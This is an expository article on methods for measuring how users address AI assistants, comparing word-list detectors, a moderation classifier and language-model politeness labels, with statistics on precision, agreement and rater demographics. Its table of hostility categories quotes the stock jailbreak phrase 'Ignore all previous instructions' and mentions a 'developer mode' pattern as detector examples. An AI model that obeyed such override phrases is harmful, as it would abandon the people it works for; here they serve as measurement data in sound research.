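A crude pattern is a reasonable choice for a dashboard. If about the same share of matches is false every week, a jump in the rate after a new release probably means something has gone wrong. The trend would mislead if the mix of users changed. All the expressions are English, so an influx of users who write in other languages would lower the rate even if they were just as annoyed.

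### Two detectors of hostility

Zeng and colleagues measured how often a word list is wrong. Their list has eight categories of hostility towards the assistant. Their data include about 1.5 million messages that users sent to 25 models between April and August 2023.

| Category | What it looks for | Messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak coercion | "Ignore all previous instructions" | 0.43% | 82.4% |
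| Sexual coercion | Demands for explicit content | 0.45% | 73.1% |
| Threats | "Shut up or I'll delete you" | 0.023% | 49.3% |
| Deceptive manipulation | False claims of authority | 0.002% | 39.1% |
| Insults | "You're useless" | 0.086% | 30.0% |
| Demanding speech | "Just answer the question" | 0.45% | 16.5% |
| Profanity | Swear words | 0.79% | 11.5% |
| Identity hate | Slurs and attacks on groups | 0.010% | 1.3% |

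The list is most precise when a phrase has only one common use. Telling a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions rarely has a second use, but swear words also appear in fiction and pasted text. The patterns for demanding language include "yes or no", which people often write when they want a model to sort items into two groups. The researchers reduced errors from pasted text by counting matches in most categories only in the first 400 or last 200 characters of messages over 800 characters.

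The second detector was OpenAI's moderation system, which had already checked every message for eleven types of harmful content. The comparison with the word list used the system's four harassment and hate categories combined. Only 10.2% of the messages that the word list flagged also had one of these flags, which is why κ was just 0.12. The word list found jailbreaks, which can contain nothing toxic, while the moderation system found requests for toxic content, such as racist jokes, that users can make without being rude to the assistant.

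At least one detector flagged 4.96% of user messages, but the final estimate of mistreatment was 0.90%. Part of this fall comes from a narrower definition. The larger figure includes every moderation category, such as sexual and violent content, and counting only harassment and hate brings it down to 3.00%. The rest comes from precision:

| Flagged by | Messages | Precision | Estimated true cases |
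|---|---|---|---|
| Word list only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Moderation system only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |

The last column adds up to about 13,500 messages, or 0.90% of the total.

Even this is not an estimate of rudeness. Multiplying each category's flag rate by its precision shows that most of the true cases the word list catches are jailbreaks and sexual coercion, which a user can attempt politely. Profanity, insults and threats together make up only about 0.13% of messages. The conversations also come from a site where people test models, so the rates may be very different in ordinary use.

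The precision figures depend on Claude Opus 4.8's judgments. Claude saw each message without the rest of the conversation, and in 13.2% of cases the matched words were missing because the stored text stopped at 600 characters. An author re-marked 107 items without seeing Claude's answers and agreed with 83% to 100% of them, depending on the task. Profanity was the only word-list category in this check, so nobody checked Claude's judgments on jailbreaks and sexual coercion, which affect the total most.

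Missed cases could matter even more. The same author checked 29 unflagged messages and found four missed cases, or 13.8% (95% confidence interval 5.5% to 30.6%). Even at 5.5%, the detectors would have missed several times more cases than the 0.90% they found, although all 29 messages came from one small part of the data. All four missed cases were attempts to pressure the model into role-play or other content, so they suggest little about missed insults.

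### Hostility after an apology

Zeng and colleagues also used both detectors to study what comes before hostility, in 721,020 pairs of an assistant's reply and the user's next message. The word list flagged 3.16% of messages that followed a reply containing an apology, and 1.66% of messages that followed a reply without one.

They reported the difference as an *odds ratio*. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups.

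| Adjusted for | Word list | Moderation system |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, hedging, length and position in the conversation | 1.56 | 2.19 |
| The same, plus whether the user's previous message was flagged | 1.25 | 1.64 |

An apology therefore goes with more hostility under both detectors, although much of the association comes from users who were already hostile.

The word list's demanding patterns cannot explain this result, even though they include "stop apologizing", which people mostly write after an apology. When the researchers dropped that category and the two others with the lowest precision, the odds ratio rose to 1.69. The moderation result also supports the finding, because the two detectors make different mistakes. It is weaker evidence about rudeness, since most of the moderation system's harassment flags are not for hostility towards the assistant.

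Assistants apologise when they have made a mistake, and the mistake may be what annoys the user, so none of this shows that apologies annoy people. Zeng and colleagues suspect that empty apologies do, since more than half of the genuine apologies they checked came with a refusal or no real answer, but they accept that only an experiment could settle the question. Models that apologised more often received less hostility overall.

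### What word lists do well, and what they miss

The problem with "stop apologizing" was visible because Zeng and colleagues published every pattern. They found other faults the same way, such as a jailbreak pattern that matches any mention of "developer mode", including an innocent question about a phone. A language model's label comes with no comparable list of rules to inspect.

Word-list results are also easy to reproduce, since anyone who runs the same software on the same messages will get the same flags, even years later. The researchers did not keep the exact prompt they gave Claude, so the only way to repeat their precision check is to label the sample again.

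A word list is also independent of the subject model, so it is useful for comparing models. The moderation system is not a word list, but it has the same advantage because it applied one classifier to every conversation. The share of conversations it flagged for harassment ranged from 0.54% for an early Claude model to 7.21% for fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model. If each model had labelled its own messages, some of that gap could have come from differences in how the models classify harassment. Most of the variation was already present in users' first messages, so it probably reflects who chose to talk to each model or what they wanted to test.

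The weaknesses are just as clear in the six messages. Zeng and colleagues' word list would flag only (e), the translation request, which would be a mistake under their own rules. Software could skip anything in quotation marks, but people often paste text without them. It is even harder to tell who an insult is aimed at, because "you" can refer to the assistant, a character in a story or the recipient of an email the user wants to improve.

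Sarcasm is the hardest case, and Li and colleagues left it for future work. A longer list would not solve it, because a delighted user could also write "Great job, genius." The only clue to the sarcasm in (c) is that something has just broken.

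## How a language model assigns a politeness label

A language model has no list of rules to inspect, but an analyst can check what text the model receives, how the instructions define the categories, whether the model reasons before it answers, and how someone calculates a percentage from the answers. A different choice at any of these steps can change the result.

Shao and colleagues published the exact question they used to produce politeness labels for Claude.ai conversations, so we can trace how the model assigns a label. The labels were 81.5% blunt, 11.6% neutral, 5.6% polite, 0.9% rude and 0.4% deferential. The procedure doesn't support the conclusion that four in five people are blunt with Claude.

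### How Clio works

Anthropic produced the labels with Clio (now called Anthropic Insights), a system that lets researchers study conversations without reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. A researcher writes a question about some attribute of a conversation, called a *facet*, and a Claude model answers it for every conversation in the sample. If the answers are free text, software groups similar ones and another Claude model writes a name and description for each group. Clio then drops any group with too few conversations or users. The researchers receive only the descriptions and counts.

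Most of this doesn't apply to the politeness question, which is multiple-choice. Clio only tallies the answers to such questions, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). So the 81.5% is the share of conversations for which a Claude model answered "blunt".

Neither Shao and colleagues nor Anthropic says which Claude model was used for the main run. Shao and colleagues name Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but only for a pilot test on public data. Tamkin and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku in 2024, so a small model is a reasonable guess for the main run too. The pilot is informative about the main run only if both used the same model.

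### One label for a whole conversation

Alavi and colleagues' model labelled single prompts, but in Clio the model receives the full transcript, including the assistant's replies, and assigns it one label. The transcript can show whether the assistant's code has just failed, which should help the model recognize sarcasm such as "Great job, genius. You broke it again." But the assistant's replies can also influence the label.

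Shao and colleagues' question also includes no rule for combining several messages into one label. Suppose a user gives eleven bare orders and then writes "thanks". The model could label the conversation polite because of the one courtesy, or blunt because most of the messages are blunt.

If one courtesy is enough, longer conversations will look more polite. Suppose every message has a 5% chance of containing a "please" or a "thank you", whatever the topic. The chance that a conversation contains at least one is then:

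- 5% with one user message
- 26% with six
- 46% with twelve

The one-courtesy rule could distort comparisons between tasks. Shao and colleagues found that conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for tasks with no lasting consequences. Users would therefore seem more polite in high-stakes tasks just because they wrote more.

The model probably didn't follow that rule, because it labelled only 6.0% of conversations polite or deferential. In Alavi and colleagues' study, GPT-4-Turbo labelled 20.8% of single prompts polite, and Šekrst and Karlić found politeness markers in 10.9% of requests from 2025. Whole conversations should contain more courtesies than single messages. But this is only weak evidence, because the users and the definitions also differed.

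An analyst could avoid the problem by labelling one message at a time and showing the model the previous few messages as context. The result would be a share of messages instead of a share of conversations, and people who write many messages would affect it more.

### Blunt or neutral?

The table lists Shao and colleagues' five categories with shortened definitions. It also shows where two of the example messages could fall if each were a user's only message.

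| Category | Share | Definition | (a) "Fix the bug." | (d) "You keep missing the null case." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | 0.9% | Dismissive, condescending or hostile towards the AI | No | Possibly, if "keep" sounds like scolding |
| Blunt | 81.5% | Terse commands or bare requests, with no softening and no acknowledgement of the AI's output | Yes | Possibly, since it is terse and unsoftened |
| Neutral | 11.6% | Matter-of-fact, neither notably polite nor impolite, without conventional politeness markers | Yes | Yes |
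| Polite | 5.6% | Uses markers such as "please", thanks or hedges, or shows appreciation | No | No |
| Deferential | 0.4% | Excessively polite, apologetic or hedged | No | No |

"Fix the bug." fits the definitions of "blunt" and "neutral" equally well. It is blunt because it is a command with no softening, and neutral because it is matter-of-fact and has no politeness markers. Choosing between the labels requires deciding whether a bare command is notably impolite, and people disagree about that.

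Message (d) is a complaint rather than a command, and it acknowledges the assistant's output, if only to criticise it, so it does not strictly meet the definition of "blunt". "Neutral" fits best, but a labeller that uses "blunt" for anything curt would apply that label instead.

Blunt and neutral together make up 93.1% of conversations. The 81.5% figure depends on where the model drew the line between the two labels. A model that drew it elsewhere could label 40% of the same conversations blunt and 53% neutral and still satisfy both definitions. It is safer to conclude that about 93% of conversations were neither noticeably courteous nor hostile.

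The polite end of the scale has a different problem, because its definition consists largely of markers. "Please write an insulting letter to my neighbour." counts as polite because it contains "please", although the Stanford raters tended to give low scores to requests that opened with that word. Hedges also count as polite, but the two in "I think the function might return null" express doubt about the code rather than consideration for the assistant. A model that follows this definition closely will behave much like a word list, so agreement between the model and a word list would be weaker evidence than it seems that the labels measure politeness.

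At the rude end of the scale, the model has to infer how the message comes across, because no set of words defines "dismissive" or "condescending". The scale therefore measures conventional markers at the polite end and something closer to perceived politeness at the rude end. This makes (c) hard to label, because "Great job" counts as appreciation if the model interprets it literally and as condescension otherwise.

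The definition of "rude" handles quoted insults well because it covers only language aimed at the AI. A model that follows it should not call "Translate: 'You are an idiot.'" rude.

### Choosing an answer

The model also had to pick one of the five categories for every conversation. Anthropic warns that Claude will make a judgment when asked for one, even if the conversation contains almost no evidence. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, Claude is asked about each user's attitude to running and might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. Anthropic recommends adding an explicit "n/a" option or filtering out irrelevant conversations first.

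Shao and colleagues included a "not applicable" option in their question about how much is at stake in a task, and 34% of conversations had no task to rate. Their question about attitudes to AI and work had a filter that only 6.8% of conversations passed. The politeness question had neither, and all but three of the 249,834 conversations received a label. This is less of a problem than in the running example, because every user addresses the assistant in some way and "neutral" is available when the tone is unremarkable. But "neutral" only works as a fallback if the model assigns it instead of "blunt" in doubtful cases, and the results suggest that it often didn't.

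Shao and colleagues told the model to assess three aspects of the task in writing, with evidence from the conversation, before it chose a category for stakes. They gave no such instruction for politeness. In the 2024 version of Clio, the software wrote the opening of Claude's reply, up to the point where the answer belonged, so Claude had to answer immediately. If the 2026 version did the same, the model chose the politeness labels without writing out any reasoning first. Written reasoning wouldn't guarantee better labels, but it might have shown how the model separated blunt from neutral.

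The number and order of the options can also matter. Shao and colleagues widened three of their numerical scales from five points to six to discourage the model from defaulting to the middle value. The politeness options run in a fixed order from rude to deferential. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), which covers an earlier study of emotional conversations, describes a prompt that lists the conversation types in random order. Shuffling keeps a bias toward early or late options from favouring the same category every time.

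The last step is to count the labels, and the result depends on how the conversations are sampled. Tamkin and colleagues describe two sampling methods. Picking conversations at random gives each the same weight, while picking the assistant's replies at random and then finding the conversations they came from favours long conversations. If politeness varies with conversation length, the two methods will give different percentages.

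Before sharing the data, Anthropic also removed the conversations that had broken its usage policies, which were fewer than 5% of the total. People who try to bully a model into breaking the rules are probably ruder than average, so the true share of rude conversations may be a little higher than 0.9%.

### A test on ten conversations

Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten random conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They labelled the conversations by hand and compared their labels with Claude Haiku 4.5's. At first the labels matched 56% of the time. They report only one figure for all the questions together, so the agreement on politeness alone is unknown. They then studied the disagreements, rewrote the questions and repeated the process until the model matched all of their labels.

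This is a sensible way to improve a question, but the final 100% may overstate accuracy on other conversations, because the researchers changed the wording until it worked on those ten. To estimate accuracy, they would need to test the final wording on conversations that had no influence on it.

Even a perfect score on ten fresh conversations would leave a lot of room for error. If the model's true accuracy is p, the chance that it gets all ten right is p¹⁰. The lowest accuracy that is still compatible with a perfect score, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

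p¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

A model that mislabels a quarter of all conversations could therefore pass. The researchers would have needed the model to label 59 new conversations, all correctly, to show that its accuracy was above 95%.

Ten random conversations also provide very little evidence about the rare categories. If rude conversations were as rare in WildChat as in the Claude.ai results, a sample of ten had about a 9% chance of including at least one. The test may therefore have included no rude conversations, the category that matters most to people who study the mistreatment of AI. A labeller that always answered "blunt" would also do quite well. If 81.5% of conversations were blunt, it would get all ten right about 13% of the time.

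WildChat also differs from Claude.ai. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's own traffic. Some of the outside researchers' questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Anthropic doesn't identify these questions, so they may not include any about politeness. It withheld all the results for one question, from a team at Oxford, because it strongly suspected that the question's bad wording had made them misleading.

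Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check their labels on the Claude.ai conversations, because privacy rules prevented them from reading any. They expect only "a small number" to be wrong. That may be true of some facets, but they have little evidence for it on politeness. They published example conversations for several other facets, but none for politeness.

### How spread out the labels are

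Shao and colleagues also ran their questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers were spread across the categories or piled up in one. They used *normalised entropy*:

normalised entropy = −(sum of p × log p) ÷ log K

Here p is the share of conversations in each category and K is the number of categories. The result is 0 if every conversation has the same label and 1 if the labels are spread evenly. They cite four facets with values from 0.75 to 0.80 as evidence that the questions produce meaningful distinctions.

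Politeness isn't one of the four, and its shares on Claude.ai give a value of only about 0.40. The change of data doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the question about stakes gives about 0.92 on the same conversations.

More than half of the apparent variety in the politeness labels comes from the split between blunt and neutral, a distinction that the definitions leave unclear. Merging the two categories lowers normalised entropy to about 0.21.

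With a value of 0.40, the politeness labels lack the kind of support that Shao and colleagues claim for their better facets. But the value doesn't measure whether the labels are correct. If nearly everyone types bare requests, an accurate labeller will put nearly everyone in one category and score low, while random labels would score close to 1.

In Tamkin and colleagues' tests, Clio recovered the topics of 19,476 artificial conversations with 94% accuracy, and reviewers judged 96% of its summaries of 200 real conversations accurate. These figures don't show how accurately a model labels politeness, because recognising that a conversation is about tax is easier than deciding whether its tone is blunt. Anthropic warns against using Clio's accuracy figures to support labels of users' emotional states, and the same caution should apply to politeness.

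### Checks against outside evidence

Anthropic has tested some of its other labels more thoroughly. For its 2025 study of emotional conversations, it asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to rate the sentiment of users' messages from very negative to very positive. It tested the same labeller on three public datasets that already had sentiment labels, using 1,000 examples from each:

| Dataset | Choices | Accuracy |
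|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 92.4% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 2 | 84.1% |
| TweetEval tweets | 3 | 67.6% |

With samples of this size, the estimates are accurate to within about three percentage points. Claude's 67.6% on the tweets was close to the best published result, 73.4%.

Anthropic reviewed the disagreements and found that most came from different definitions rather than clear mistakes. Its prompt told Claude to rate the emotion in the wording and ignore the subject, so a message about feeling at peace with death would count as positive. The datasets instead record the writer's opinion of the subject. A review that calmly explains why a film is bad might be neutral under the prompt's definition and negative under the datasets' definition.

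This is reassuring about Claude's ability to follow instructions, but it means that an accuracy figure partly measures how well two definitions match. The same would happen with politeness, because a model that follows Shao and colleagues' definitions perfectly would still disagree with raters who think a bare command is civil.

Anthropic's use of the sentiment labels was also easier to justify. It compared the first three and last three user messages in each conversation to see whether the mood had changed. If Claude rates everything slightly too negatively, the error affects both sets of messages and largely cancels out. The claim that 81.5% of conversations are blunt involves no such comparison, so a similar bias in the labels would distort the percentage.

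In the same study, three people labelled 100 real Claude conversations that users had submitted, for example with feedback or a bug report. Claude agreed with them on 84% to 94% of conversations, depending on the question. People who send feedback may not be typical users, but the sample at least came from Claude, and it was ten times as large as the one Shao and colleagues had for each facet.

The best check on a model's labels uses evidence that doesn't come from reading the text. For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model read the transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and assigned each to one of nine kinds of work. Claude Code also automatically records whether a session added or deleted any lines of code. More than 90% of the sessions the model labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes.

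This check is partial because the labels also distinguish between building something new and fixing something old, and a count of changed lines can't show which the user was doing. Anthropic acknowledges that such labels are hard to validate at scale and that many sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

Nothing records perceived politeness automatically, so the closest equivalent to the count of changed lines is a set of ratings by people who did not help write the definitions.

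### Five runs that agree

It is much easier to run the same model again and see whether its answers change. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, show that a good result on this check can be misleading. They used data from the European Commission's public consultation on its plans to regulate AI, in which 348 organisations and individuals had both submitted a written statement and answered survey questions about their concerns. They ran Qwen3.5, a large open model, five times to score each statement from 0 to 5 on concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance of being able to explain what AI systems do.

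The five runs were almost identical. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between texts and not between runs, was above 0.99 for all three. But the scores had little to do with the survey answers:

| Topic | Correlation with the survey answer |
|---|---|
| Safety | 0.03 |
| Rights | 0.18 |
| Explainability | 0.10 |

The scores didn't separate the topics well either. The model's rights score correlated almost as strongly with the survey answer on explainability (0.16) as with the one on rights.

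Batzdorfer and Santagiustina attribute much of the mismatch to a difference in the questions. The model judged how much a statement discussed safety risks, while survey respondents reported how worried they were. Someone who isn't very worried can still write at length about safety because a consultation seems to require it. The mismatch also varied by group, with business associations expressing much more concern in their statements than in the survey and public authorities expressing less. Using the model's scores to compare the two groups' worries would therefore produce a systematic error, which repeated scoring would not remove.

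The model's scores matched across five runs, but their low correlations with the survey answers show that they can't replace those answers. The model may still have read the statements correctly, since the survey is an imperfect measure of concern and the researchers treat it as one.

Politeness labels could fail in the same way, because a model could label "Fix the bug." as blunt in all five runs even if most users would call it neutral. A more informative test would be to slightly reword Shao and colleagues' definitions of the two categories and count how many of the 81.5% change label.

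## Comparing model labels with human ratings and word lists

A model's politeness labels can agree with human ratings and still measure something else, such as mood. Polite messages are often cheerful and rude ones are often angry, so a model that detected only mood would agree with people about politeness much of the time. To check for this, an analyst has to measure mood as well.

### Two traits, three methods

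In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the *multitrait-multimethod matrix* as a way to check whether a method measures the trait it is meant to measure. The matrix is a table of correlations between scores for at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. Here the traits could be politeness and *sentiment*, meaning how positive or negative a message is. People, a language model and a word list would each score every message on both.

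The numbers in this matrix are invented. Those in brackets are reliabilities, and the rest are correlations.

| | People: politeness | People: sentiment | Model: politeness | Model: sentiment | List: politeness | List: sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: politeness | (0.83) | | | | | |
| People: sentiment | 0.40 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Model: politeness | 0.60 | 0.55 | (0.97) | | | |
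| Model: sentiment | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.70 | (0.98) | | |
| List: politeness | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 | (1.00) | |
| List: sentiment | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.30 | (1.00) |

The word list's reliability is 1.00 because it always gives the same message the same score. The 0.83 for people is the estimated reliability of POPQUORN's average ratings, so even a perfect measure of politeness would correlate with those averages at only about 0.91, the square root of 0.83.

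The model's politeness labels correlate with people's politeness ratings at 0.60, compared with 0.35 for the word list. This is convergent evidence that the labels measure politeness, and on this comparison the model looks much better than the list. But the list correlates more strongly with the model's labels (0.45) than with people's ratings, so words like "please" may affect the model's labels more than they affect people's ratings.

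The model's labels separate politeness from sentiment less well than people's ratings do. People's ratings of the two traits correlate at 0.40, so the traits do overlap, and a good measure should show a similar overlap. The model's labels for the two traits correlate at 0.70, which is higher than the 0.60 correlation between the model's labels and people's ratings of politeness. The labels therefore fail Campbell and Fiske's criterion that two methods' scores for one trait should correlate more strongly than one method's scores for two traits.

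The 0.70 correlation between the model's politeness and sentiment labels could come partly from asking one model both questions. That can't explain why its politeness label correlates with people's sentiment ratings at 0.55, nearly as high as its 0.60 correlation with their politeness ratings. The politeness label also correlates equally with the word list's politeness and sentiment scores (0.45 each). The model's sentiment label separates the two better, correlating at 0.75 with people's sentiment ratings and at only 0.45 with their politeness ratings. The model therefore measures sentiment well, but its politeness label partly measures sentiment too.

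A *partial correlation* shows how much this matters. It estimates whether the model gives more polite labels to more positive messages when people rate those messages as equally polite:

(0.55 − 0.60 × 0.40) ÷ √((1 − 0.60²) × (1 − 0.40²)) ≈ 0.42

A perfect measure of politeness would get about 0.20 here because the human averages contain some noise, but 0.42 is about twice that. If an analyst used this label to compare bug reports with brainstorming requests, the bug reports would look ruder just because they contain bad news.

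The matrix can only detect confusion with traits it includes. Sentiment is a sensible trait to include when testing a "rude" label. For a "blunt" label, like the one in Shao and colleagues' study of Claude.ai conversations, directness would be a better choice, because a bare request can be direct without being unpleasant.

### Rare labels and misleading accuracy

Correlations suit scores on a scale. For yes-or-no labels, such as rude or not rude, researchers usually report Cohen's κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance.

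Suppose people consider 10 of 1,000 messages rude. A model flags 10 messages and gets half of them right:

| | Rude according to people | Not rude according to people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 985 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The model labels 990 of the 1,000 messages correctly, so its accuracy is 99%. But chance agreement is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9802, so κ = (0.99 − 0.9802) ÷ (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.49. Half of the model's flags are wrong, and it misses half of the rude messages. A model that never flagged anything would also have 99% accuracy, but its κ would be 0.

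κ has a weakness of its own, which is that it changes with how common rudeness is. Take a model that catches 90% of rude messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On a test set that is half rude, its κ is 0.85. On ordinary messages, of which perhaps 1% are rude, κ falls to 0.25, because about 50 false alarms in every 1,000 messages swamp the nine correct flags. Researchers often build balanced test sets so that they have enough rude messages to study. Those results can make a labeller seem far better than it will be in use.

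### Collecting human labels for the comparison

People have to read messages that the model did not flag as well as those it did. Reading only the flagged messages is the easiest check, but in the example it would show that five of the ten flags were right and would not reveal the five rude messages that the model missed.

A small random sample may not be enough. If raters read 100 of the 990 unflagged messages, there is a 59% chance they will see none of the five misses. Another detector can help find them. Suppose a word list flags 40 of the 990. Raters could read all 40 and a random 100 of the remaining 950, counting each of those 100 as 9.5 messages. If they found three rude messages among the 40 and one among the 100, the estimate would be 3 + 9.5 = 12.5 misses. The true number is five, so the estimate is noisy, but it does estimate the total number of misses among all 990 messages.

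Raters also shouldn't see the model's label. A rater who is unsure about a borderline message such as "You keep missing the null case" may accept "rude" if the screen already shows that answer. Correcting a model's labels by hand, as Šekrst and Karlić did, can produce good labels, but the number of corrections is a poor measure of the model's accuracy if reviewers tend to accept the labels they see. Raters should get flagged and unflagged messages mixed in random order, so that they can't infer the model's label from a message's inclusion. If the model saw the earlier part of the conversation, the raters should see it too.

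Finally, the analyst needs to know how well an individual rater agrees with the majority. Even when a model's agreement with the majority is low, such as a κ of 0.3, an individual rater's may not be much higher. To measure a rater's agreement, the analyst compares their labels with the majority labels of the other raters. Including the rater's own vote in the majority would inflate the agreement.

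In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Liang Yue and Eric Vance used this method on 1.25 million online news comments that crowd workers had rated for toxicity. A single rater's κ with the others was 0.43, while the language models' κ with the raters' majority ranged from 0.10 to 0.33. Every model therefore agreed with the raters less than a single rater did, though single raters were not very reliable either.

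### Agreement on politeness itself

Beating a single rater at labelling politeness proves little. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from the social sciences. Two tasks were to classify requests from the Stanford Politeness Corpus as polite or impolite, one using 3,298 requests from Stack Exchange and the other 2,171 from Wikipedia. Each set is almost exactly half of its full collection, so it probably contains only the clear cases, without the middle half of requests ranked by politeness.

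Krippendorff's alpha among the raters was 0.26 for Stack Exchange and 0.38 for Wikipedia, the lowest values the study reports for any task. Baumann and colleagues formally tested whether a model can replace a single rater on five tasks, including these two. The test compares the model with each rater in turn on how well they represent the remaining raters. The model passes if it does about as well as at least half of the individual raters. The researchers gave the models a small advantage because human labels cost more.

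When raters disagree this much, each one is easy to beat, so a model can pass without being very accurate. Baumann and colleagues warn that a pass doesn't guarantee correct conclusions from the labels. They also found that, across all their tasks, the F1 scores of the best and worst prompts for the same model differed by more than ten percentage points on average. An agreement figure therefore applies only to the model and prompt used to measure it, and a study that changes the prompt needs to measure agreement again.

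A newer study shows how much the figure can also depend on the test set. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models play Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly a wolf. To find out whether politeness affected the game, they needed a model to judge which of Brown and Levinson's strategies each player was using: bald on record, positive politeness, negative politeness or off record.

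To test the judge, the researchers took 13 statements from earlier games and had a model rewrite each one in all four styles. Two of the researchers classified the 52 rewrites without seeing the intended style. They agreed on 43 (κ = 0.77), and the judge matched their label on 91% of those 43 (κ = 0.88).

That is a strong result, but the test was easy. It left out the nine items on which the researchers disagreed, which were probably the hardest. Each rewrite was also meant to be a recognisable example of its style. The off-record rewrites often went too far, and both researchers thought that only 8% of them kept the original meaning.

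The researchers then tested the judge on 135 items from a dataset by Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in which people give feedback on someone's performance, such as a recital. Accuracy fell to 70% and κ to 0.59. The judge correctly labelled all 31 bald statements but only one of the 14 off-record ones.

Li and colleagues explain this by noting that the original annotators could see the speaker's private opinion. If a speaker who privately gave a recital 0 out of 3 says "It was interesting", the remark hints at a bad review. Without the score, it could just as well be mild praise. The judge was given only the words, which don't show what the speaker was hinting at.

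This explains the off-record cases well, but they account for only 13 of about 40 errors. The private opinions might also have helped with some of the other 27 or so, which were on items with different labels, but the researchers don't show this, and the judge may simply be less accurate outside the game.

The judge's labels for the game itself give another reason for doubt. It labelled 1,429 ordinary statements from Werewolf three times each, and the majority label was bald for 88% of them. The three runs disagreed on 81 of the 178 statements that the judge placed in other categories, and nobody checked these labels by hand. So the judge was least consistent about the categories that were rare in the game, although its test had represented all the categories evenly. Messages to a chatbot are probably just as lopsided, since most seem to be plain requests.

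A model can also fill in information that a text leaves out. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three models short texts about people who shared a name with a celebrity. The models had to label details such as the person's occupation, using only the text, and could answer "cannot determine". When the text contradicted the facts about the celebrity, all three models followed the text. But when the text didn't mention an occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often for the celebrity's name than for made-up names. Promising a bonus for specific answers increased such errors by 12.4 points.

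The result may not carry over to politeness, because a user's intention is harder to establish than an occupation. But it suggests that a "cannot tell" option, though useful, won't always stop a model from guessing what a sarcastic or evasive user meant. Human raters may make the same guess, as Wang and Song point out for people who recognise the celebrity, and high agreement between the model and the raters would then hide the guessing.

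### Whose ratings do the models match?

Agreement with the average rater can also hide differences between groups of raters. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023), a later version of *Aligning with Whom?*, Sun, Choi and colleagues had nine models rate the politeness of the POPQUORN emails and measured how far each model's ratings were from each group's average. The earlier tilt towards White raters appeared in all nine models, and all but GPT-3.5 and a small open model also leaned slightly towards women.

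The racial gap may be partly due to the smaller number of Black and Asian raters. With fewer than seven ratings per email, the "average" Black or Asian rating was often a single person's, which varies more than an average of four or five. A model's labels would therefore tend to be further from the smaller groups' ratings even if the model had no racial bias.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, repeated the comparison with 23 open-weight models and dealt with this problem directly. They used the same emails, along with ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were and how intimate tweets were. Instead of a single rating, they took the probability that the model gave to each point on a five-point scale and compared it with the spread of answers from each group. Their similarity score is

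similarity = 1 − (average distance to move ÷ 4)

where the distance is how many points along the scale you would have to move the model's probabilities to reproduce the group's answers. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

The models were again closer to White raters than to Black or Asian ones. For models trained to follow instructions, the gap in similarity between White and Black raters averaged 0.047, equivalent to about a fifth of the raters changing their ratings by one point. The gap shrank when the researchers compared groups with equal numbers of raters, but the order of the groups stayed the same for these models. The models also matched college-educated raters best. They matched men and women about equally well, so the slight tilt towards women in the earlier study may depend on the models or the measurement method.

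Age may matter more than race or gender. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that the politeness ratings in POPQUORN differ most between age groups. Occhipinti and colleagues found that models without instruction training were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most instruction-trained models were closest to the youngest, though this varied between tasks.

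A much larger error was that the models rated emails from every group as less polite than people did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average rating was 0.38, compared with 0.58 for people. On the original five-point scale, the averages were 2.5 and 3.3. This 0.8-point difference equals the average effect of rewriting an email to make it more polite.

A correlation would not reveal this difference in average scores. If a model marked every email down by the same 0.8 points, it would still rank them perfectly and show high correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. But a study that used its scores to count messages below some politeness threshold would count far too many. Studies therefore need to report average scores alongside correlations.

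Telling a model to answer as a member of a group does not reliably fix a group gap. In Sun and colleagues' tests, it made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse at predicting Black raters' politeness scores. Occhipinti and colleagues found that such instructions often improved politeness ratings, but mostly because they raised ratings in general, which partly corrected the models' harshness. Asian raters, for example, gave lower politeness scores than average, yet telling a model to answer as an Asian rater raised its scores. Researchers who need to know how a particular group would take a message have to ask some of its members.

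### The word "you"

Human ratings can also expose a specific cue that a model handles badly, as Yue and Vance found in October 2026 with forms of "you" in news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no form of "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

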